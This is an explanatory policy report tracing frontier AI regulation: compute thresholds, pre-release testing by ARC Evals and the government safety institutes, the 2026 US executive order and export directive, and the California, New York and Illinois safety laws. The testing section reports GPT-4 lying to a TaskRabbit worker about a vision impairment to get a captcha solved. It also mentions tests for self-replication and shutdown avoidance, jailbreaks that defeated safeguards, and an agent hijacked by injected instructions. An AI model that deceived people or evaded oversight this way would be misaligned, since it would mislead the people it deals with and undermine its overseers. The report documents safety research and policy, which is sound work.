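Meta trained Llama with 3.8 times the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, so the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk. Because Meta released it before August 2025, the company has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Publishing a model's weights, as Meta did, can exempt a developer from some documentation duties, but not if the model has systemic risk. Meta would have struggled to rebut the presumption in 2024, when Llama matched the best models on many benchmarks, but should find this easy by 2027 because the most advanced models are now far ahead. A company that fine-tuned Llama would also become a provider if it used more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for the fine-tuning, a third of the original total.

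Under the interim test in Biden's order, Meta would not have had to report this model to the government, because it would have needed 2.6 times as much compute to reach the threshold. It is not a frontier model under the California, New York or Illinois laws either. Meta's revenue is hundreds of times the $500 million limit, but that matters only if the company trains a model above 10^26 operations. The model also falls below the threshold in South Korea's decree.

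The state laws add the compute from later modifications to the original total, so another company that trained Llama further, using more than 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, would pass the American threshold of 10^26 and become a frontier developer. This closes the loophole for published weights that Anderljung and colleagues had noticed.

The Forum's relative definition would probably have included Llama 3.1 when it came out, because it beat the original GPT-4, then 16 months old, on most standard benchmarks. It would have lost the label within about a year, once stronger models from mid-2024 had been in wide use for 12 months.

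The order's full definition is the hardest to apply because it depended on how dangerous a model was. Meta had volunteers plan imaginary chemical and biological attacks with and without Llama, and found that the model gave them no significant help. But the definition also covered models that someone could easily modify to be dangerous, and anyone can download Llama's weights and retrain them.

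## How did testing before release become government practice?

Before an American company can sell a new medicine, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to accept its evidence that the medicine is safe and effective. In 2016 two lawyers proposed something similar for algorithms. In 2023 AI safety researchers described how to test a model for catastrophic dangers, but they let the developer decide whether to release it. Governments adopted the researchers' tests and also left the decision to the companies. In June 2026 the US government departed from this practice by forcing two models off the market.

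### A drug agency for algorithms

In *An FDA for Algorithms*, circulated in 2016 and published in 2017, the American lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that criminal law and lawsuits could not cope with complex algorithms and that a new federal agency should review some of them before sale. The agency would sort algorithms into classes by their design, complexity and potential for harm. It could keep certain classes off the market until trials had shown that they were safe and worked. It could also restrict how people used an algorithm and require companies to disclose information.

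Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown what the drugs do. Tutt thought the same approach suited "black-box" algorithms, whose workings are too complicated to follow. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, discusses his proposal and warns that approval could become a box-ticking exercise and help companies capture their regulator.

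In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer, a lawyer in Oregon, proposed a softer system in which Congress would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe. A company could still sell an uncertified system, but it would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims would not have to prove that the company had been careless. Victims of a certified system would have to prove negligence.

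Scherer also took up the safety community's main worry, loss of control. He distinguished a loss of local control, when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, when no human can. Tutt's agency, by contrast, was mainly a consumer protection body.

Congress acted on neither proposal. The comparison with drugs came up again in May 2023, when the psychologist Gary Marcus asked senators for an FDA-style safety review before widespread release. Sam Altman suggested licences at the same hearing.

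### Testing for extreme risks

AI safety researchers wanted to know whether a model could help a malicious user cause a catastrophe, or cause one by itself. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, made the best-known early attempt to test this. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the centre's evaluation team, ARC Evals, which later became the independent organisation METR.

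The team tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They connected it to a program that ran the code it wrote, and gave it tasks such as setting up a language model on a new server and tricking a particular person into revealing a password. In one test, the model asked a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

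OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating on its own. The evidence was preliminary, because ARC Evals could not train the model further on the tasks and did not test the final version, which was more capable in some relevant ways. ARC Evals had no say over the release.

In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and 20 co-authors described a general procedure in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The co-authors included Christiano, Markus Anderljung, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper called for developers to test what harm a model could do and, separately, whether it was inclined to do it. Its list of dangerous capabilities included cyberattacks, deception, manipulation, help with weapons, and self-proliferation, which ARC Evals had looked for. The paper recommended that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if it was capable enough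 to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it had harmful aims.

The developer would run these tests during training and again before release, and would slow down or stop if the results were alarming. Outside researchers and auditors would test the model too. Under the proposal, governments would eventually require outside audits of very capable models, but the scheme centered on the developer's own decisions.

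The two traditions place the burden of proof differently. Tutt's agency would keep a product off the market until its maker had shown that it was safe. Under Shevlane's procedure, a model would normally go on sale unless the tests found a danger and the developer acted on the finding. Shevlane and his co-authors acknowledged the weakness in this approach. Tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, and a model might behave well only during testing.

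### The promises of 2023

Governments first relied on promises from companies. In June 2023, Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. In July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that their own staff and outside experts would test their models before release.

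The White House text listed what testers should look for: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, social harms such as bias, and the capacity of models to copy themselves, or "self-replicate". Ordinary ChatGPT users had little reason to worry about this in 2023, but ARC Evals had published tests of it four months before the White House text. The inclusion of self-replication is good evidence that the safety researchers' work had reached the White House.

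The companies' July 2023 promises covered only models more powerful than the best ones then available. They did not require the companies to act on test results.

At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help to test new models before and after release. This agreement had more practical effect than the declaration, but neither was binding.

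Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the summit. Vice President Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute that week, and the Commerce Department put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. Shevlane's co-author Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, and another co-author, Jade Leung, became chief technology officer of the British one.

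Neither institute could require companies to hand over a model. In April 2024, *Politico* reported that most of the leading companies had not yet given the British institute access to new models before release. In May the institute published test results for five unnamed models that were already public. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are instructions that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

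On 29 August 2024, the American institute announced formal agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that improved its access, letting it test major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and gave the institute no power to delay a launch.

### One joint test

The two institutes carried out their first joint pre-release test that autumn, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did not publish how many days of access they had, but in their report of 19 November 2024 they described their time and resources as limited.

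The American and British institutes tested the model's safeguards and its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and compared the results with those of earlier models. The American institute gave it 40 public hacking exercises. The model solved 32.5 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model. The British institute used its own exercises, sorted by difficulty. At the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity, the new model succeeded in 36 per cent of attempts, compared with 29 per cent for the best earlier model. Together, these results suggest at most a small advance in hacking ability.

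Testers at both institutes could usually get past the model's safeguards with jailbreaks that were already known and obtain answers it should have refused to give. According to the report, other companies' models had the same weakness.

Anthropic had released the model on 22 October, four weeks before the report appeared, and said that the institutes had tested it and that the existing safety measures remained appropriate. The institutes told readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether the model was fit for release. Two governments had done the kind of test that Shevlane wanted, but had not made the decision about release that Tutt wanted an agency to make.

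Some tests did lead to changes. In 2025, government testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a web browser for its user. By combining the flaws with a trick that made the agent follow an attacker's instructions, they could take over a user's session in about half of their attempts. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Companies have their own reasons to fix such flaws, so this case does not show what would happen if a test result threatened an entire launch.

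### New names for the institutes

In February 2025, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security, including weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security" and said CAISI would be industry's main contact for voluntary testing.

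Testing continued, partly because the agreements with companies did not depend on Biden's revoked order. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan also called for the government to lead in evaluating national security risks from frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI stayed with CAISI under renegotiated agreements.

### Mythos and the voluntary order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software first. According to CSIS, the model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure of the practical gain in finding them.

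No law required Anthropic to hold the model back, and the next company to build a similar one might release it. The administration had come to office promising deregulation, but Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said it was studying an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The FDA applies the same standard to drugs.

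On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that this came a day after reports that the administration might require clearance for new models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers measure what a model can do without first breaking its defences. Staff from other agencies could take part, and some testing could take place on classified systems.

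The White House planned to sign its order in late May and invited the heads of AI companies, but then called off the signing. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access before release. The final version asked for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

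The text of the order is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to set up the following procedure within 60 days:

1. Agencies design a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
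3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to protect important systems such as hospitals and power grids.

The 30 days end when the model is released to partners, which may be well before the public launch. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance before a model's release. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interprets this clause as a rejection of the "FDA for AI" that people in Washington had been discussing. It adds that the same order creates a government test that such an agency would need, one that can show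 when a model has become dangerous.

Biden's order used a compute threshold, while Trump's uses a model's tested ability, so Trump's could also cover a small, efficient model. But the threshold in Trump's order is classified and depends on how the finished model performs, so a company cannot calculate in advance whether its model will cross it and has to ask.

The order is also much narrower than the researchers' lists. It covers only hacking and does not mention biological weapons, deception or self-replication. It does not name CAISI either, although it gives the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, a consulting role. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, treats the order and a national security memorandum of 6 June as signs of a more cautious policy, even though both are meant to speed up the use of AI.

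### The June directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with a more restricted model, Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June, the company received a government directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, it switched off both models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

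The government had used export controls (Kahn, 2026). These rules require a licence to send sensitive goods or technology abroad, and they treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export". Applied to an online service, they can force a company to withdraw it from everyone, because most companies do not know each user's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive to Anthropic an escalation and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Three days later, Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, discussed the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

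Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was. Amazon had reported a way to get around Fable's safeguards, and officials said that Anthropic had not taken the report seriously. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official accused the company of "recklessness". Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this had exposed a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. The directive gave no technical details, so outsiders could not check either account.

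Anthropic also argued that no company can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that a government would stop nearly all new releases if it recalled models over narrow jailbreaks. The argument has some force, since the 2024 tests found Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards easy to defeat and nobody recalled it. But weak safeguards that mattered little in a model with modest hacking skills could be a serious problem in a much more capable one.

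Before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, the British institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. The suspension, the only case in which the US government stopped a model, followed a report from another company and was not prompted by these tests.

The directive no longer stands. On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), but Fable 5 remained restricted. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, in a letter that Fox Business quotes in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures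 for these and future models. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### How voluntary is the framework?

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. The company had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration agreed to a wide launch on 8 July, though no published order had required OpenAI to wait.

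The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events amount to a licensing regime with no law behind it. On this view, a company that has just seen a rival lose its main product will not treat a request as optional. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly describes the June order as creating an involuntary approval system in practice.

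The evidence from GPT-5.6 supports this, though OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway, since it already had a testing agreement with the government and an interest in good relations with it. The Center for American Progress also raises the possibility of retaliation, because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. If retaliation was a motive, the directive is weaker evidence of how the government would treat a company it liked.

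Secrecy makes the framework hard to judge. The administration finished it in early August and briefed a group of companies, but had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026). The order made the tests and the coverage threshold secret, but it did not classify the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out, and observers had expected to see it. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release the text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that month that he had not. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it limited the sharing of models with other governments.

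On 29 September six companies signed another voluntary accord with Trump, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Reuters reported in December that the companies had until the end of the year to form safety teams and hire outside auditors. Like the 2023 promises, the accord creates no power to block a release.

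### Who can stop a release?

The US government can stop some releases, as it did in June, but it has no general power to approve models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the June order could not have created mandatory licensing, because the president would need either an existing statute, which the order does not cite, or a new one from Congress. It predicted that courts would quickly block an attempt without such authority. The export directive avoided this problem by using the Commerce Department's existing powers, but those powers concern foreign access. A company that offered a model only to Americans, and could prove who they were, would have a strong argument that an export rule did not apply. Anthropic complied, and the controls ended after 18 days without a court settling the question. A broader approval system might also face a First Amendment challenge, since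 courts may treat some software and its output as protected speech.

The EU's AI Office can restrict or recall a model if its developer breaks the AI Act, but developers do not need the office's permission to release one. The British institute gets access to models by agreement with developers and cannot block a release.

China comes closest to Tutt's arrangement. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if their service could influence public opinion. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes this as a government veto over which AI products people can use and what they may say, and warns that American vetting could develop in the same direction. The Chinese rules grew out of controls on online content, with little influence from Tutt or Shevlane.

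The American power to restrict software through export rules is also older than the safety proposals. The US government used it against strong encryption in the 1990s, and an official who remembered that dispute could have thought of applying the rules to a hacking tool without reading a paper on extreme risks. The researchers' influence is clearer in the tests themselves, including the White House's mention of self-replication in 2023, and in the staff and early methods of the two institutes. The link is much weaker by 2026, when the NSA was setting the threshold and hacking was the only ability that counted.

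Anthropic said in its June statement that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with disclosure and court review. Congress has passed neither proposal, nor a Senate bill that would give the government 45 days of access.

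## How did companies' safety policies become state law?

Outside China, developers usually decide for themselves whether to release a model. In 2023, companies began writing safety frameworks, which say in advance what would make them hold a model back, but these documents had no legal force. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

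### Responsible scaling

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. A week later ARC Evals, soon to become METR, described the general idea as a policy in which a developer states how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. METR wanted every policy to cover which capabilities would be too dangerous, what protections were in place, how the company would test for dangerous capabilities, what it would do if it found them, and how outsiders could check that it had followed its plan.

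Anthropic modelled its safety levels on those of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its own models at Level 2. Level 3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that showed a limited ability to act on their own. The company would test a model each time its effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, grew fourfold. If its models were about to become too dangerous for its existing safeguards, it would pause training until it had strengthened them. Anthropic used compute to decide when to test and the results to decide what to do next, an arrangement Heim recommended to governments seven months later.

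The idea spread quickly. Just before the Bletchley summit, the British government listed "responsible capability scaling" first among nine recommended practices. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president, explained the logic in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain capability. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make it hard for users to get that help and for thieves to steal the model. If the protections were not ready, the developer would have to delay. People who disagree about when such a model will exist can still agree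 on this promise, because those who think the danger is science fiction expect that the protections will never be required.

This is also its weakness, because an if-then commitment requires little of a company until the condition is met, and the company then has to decide whether to keep a promise that has suddenly become difficult to keep. Siméon Campos, who runs the French organisation SaferAI, made another objection in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). He argued that in established risk management, people first decide how much risk is acceptable and then show that they are below that level. A scaling policy lets the company decide both what counts as dangerous and which protections are good enough.

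On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments had no enforcement mechanism, and some signatories missed the deadline. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025.

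### The promises under pressure

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. The safeguards included filters against such requests and better protection for the model's weights. The policy had changed what Anthropic did, but the company did not have to pause because the safeguards were ready in time.

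Competition made the companies' safety policies harder to maintain. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on. The argument may be correct, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it made the commitment. According to The Next Web, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement in November 2026 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited this decision.

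The strongest reason to turn a pause commitment into law would be that a statute can apply to every large developer at once, so none of them has to stop alone. California came close to enacting such a law in 2024, but the laws states have passed since do not include a pause requirement.

### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The early version proposed duties for developers and the companies that rented them computing power, and a new state body to oversee them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Legislators dropped the proposed regulator in August, leaving a smaller board that would mainly update definitions and guidance. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August and the Senate 30–9 the next day, according to an encyclopedia article, *Safe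 and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* required a developer, before training a model, to write a safety and security protocol and be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The developer could not stop copies that other people had already downloaded, so the duty had less effect for companies that publish their weights.

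Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also owed a duty of reasonable care, a negligence standard under which a court asks what a sensible company would have done.

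Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill took no account of whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and so applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, but did not want to wait for a catastrophe before acting.

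Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, had raised another objection, writing to legislators that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist" (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024). He had a point about audits, since there was no accepted standard for judging whether a model was safe enough to release.

### The California report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three academics would help the state develop a better approach. They were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court judge who led the Carnegie Endowment at the time. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025.

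The report took no position on particular bills. It drew on cases such as the tobacco industry, where companies had concealed known harms, and argued that government should first make AI companies disclose more. It recommended published safety practices, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. It described a compute threshold as useful but incomplete and suggested combining it with other criteria.

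This is one of the clearest cases of influence in the record, because the findings at the start of SB 53 cite the report twice, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) also observes that the law adopts key elements of the report. But the basic design was already in Wiener's earlier bill, which included a written safety protocol, whistleblower protections and incident reports. The academics' report made it easier for the governor, who had vetoed those provisions, to sign them in a milder form.

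### SB 53 clause by clause

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. His office's statement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as protecting the public while helping the industry grow.

| Clause | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | More than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in computing costs, plus expensive modifications of such models | More than 10^26 FLOP, including later modifications |
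| Covered companies | Developers of covered models | All frontier developers, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Written policy | Safety protocol before training | Published framework, which the company must follow |
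| Shutdown | Ability to shut down before training starts | No duty |
| Release | Ban if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Report published by the time of release |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty of care |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

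The veto message does not explain this table well. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models, yet SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test that narrows the main duties further. SB 53's duties also do not depend on whether a company uses a model in a high-risk setting. The legislature conceded his point about small models in a finding that models behind the frontier may become dangerous and need further legislation. The law's demands changed more. SB 1047 would have let a court decide that a company should not have released a model, while compliance with SB 53 depends on whether the company published what it had to and did what it said it would.

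A framework under SB 53 must cover ten subjects. The central ones are the thresholds a company uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and the protections it applies when a model reaches them. This is Karnofsky's if-then structure. The thresholds may be "multiple-tiered", which fits Anthropic's levels and similar schemes. The company must also describe how it uses outside evaluators, secures unreleased weights, and deals with a model that gets around oversight during internal use.

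Nothing on the list matches the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model at all. A company has to explain how it reviews its protections when deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't have to name any result that would stop the release. The law also lets the company set its own thresholds, which Campos had criticized in the voluntary policies.

SB 53's penalties are much lower than those proposed in SB 1047. Under SB 1047, which the state attorney general would have enforced, a first penalty could have reached $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, and more for a costlier one (Pillsbury, 2024). SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that makes $500 million, though penalties for several violations could add up. The EU can fine the same company €15 million.

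Frontier developers below the revenue limit must publish basic facts about new models and report critical incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so these duties are weaker for small companies than they look. The whistleblower rules can be enforced against small developers, because an employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

In place of the shutdown and audit clauses, the law mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Nobody outside the company would otherwise see these assessments. An earlier version of the bill also required outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The September amendments that gave the bill its final form appear in the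 California Legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature started with a stricter bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced on 27 March 2025, originally required annual outside audits and protected employees who reported dangers. It set penalties of up to 5 per cent of the computing cost of all a company's frontier models for a first violation, and up to 15 per cent for later ones. A company that planned to become a large developer would have had to publish a safety protocol before it started training.

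The legislature passed a shorter version in June. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) does not require audits, protect employees or impose any duty before training. It kept the ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It set penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047's percentages give the same amounts for a model at that bill's $100 million cost threshold. The drafters may have calculated the penalties that way or just chosen round numbers.

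This version also covered models distilled from a frontier model, which a compute threshold alone can miss, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, and negotiated a compromise with its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores. A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards, and Hochul signed the original on those terms on 19 December 2025. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

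The amending act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the June text with California's definitions and most of California's duties. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. The act removes the ban on dangerous releases, the rule on distilled models, the duty to record tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and the attorney general's express power to seek an injunction. It cuts the penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. IAPP (2026), a privacy professionals' association, calls this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states copy California.

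Some differences from California's law survived. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A framework must describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how the company "approaches" it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, will administer the law and charge large developers for the cost. It can also write rules, including additional reporting requirements. Large developers must file a statement of ownership and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The office does not judge the model, so the filing is a registration, not a licence application. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which is small for a company of that size.

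### Illinois and the return of the audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It had passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's definitions and the ten subjects a framework must cover, and adopts New York's 72-hour deadline and its penalties of $1 million and $3 million. It also requires an annual outside audit, which both other states had removed.

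Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. In the report, the auditor must explain whether the company substantially complied, describe material deviations and assess internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and it violates the law if it skips the audit.

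The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, which requires the company to follow its own framework. The law does not require the auditor to decide whether the framework is good enough or the model is safe. A company with a vague framework could pass more easily than one that imperfectly followed a demanding framework.

This limit also makes the audit feasible, because Meta's objection about missing standards applies much less to an auditor who compares a company's conduct with a written document. The Illinois radio station Rewind 93.5 reported that late amendments, made partly to satisfy Anthropic and Senate Republicans, specified the auditor's qualifications and protected proprietary information. According to Illinois Senate Democrats, a technical adviser to the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, said it replaces blind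 trust with disclosures that can be verified.

The bill texts show that New York's March draft included a similar audit requirement but the version the legislature passed in June did not, so New York never had an audit law. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, incorrectly says that the state had "initially passed" the requirement before removing it.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the three laws appear to be intentionally coordinated, with California contributing transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois audits. Their identical definitions show that legislators copied from each other. A joint plan is less likely, since New York first passed a quite different law and adopted California's text only when its governor insisted. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around published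 frameworks and also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says a draft federal bill of June 2026 closely tracks the state laws too.

### When each duty begins

Law firms and news sites disagree about the effective dates. *From Transparency to Oversight*, by the law firm Kilpatrick, gives 1 July 2027 for New York, but the amending act sets 1 January 2027. The original New York act was to take effect 90 days after becoming law, or about 19 March 2026. Read literally, that stricter version was therefore in force for roughly a week before Hochul signed its replacement.

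Illinois moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 only for the framework and the audit, although Rewind 93.5 reported this as a change to the law's effective date. The duty to file a disclosure statement starts on 1 January 2027. The sections on transparency reports, incidents and whistleblowers have no start date of their own, so they take effect with the act as a whole, which the governor's office says is also on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same two-stage start.

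| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Incident reports required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Annual, from 1 January 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
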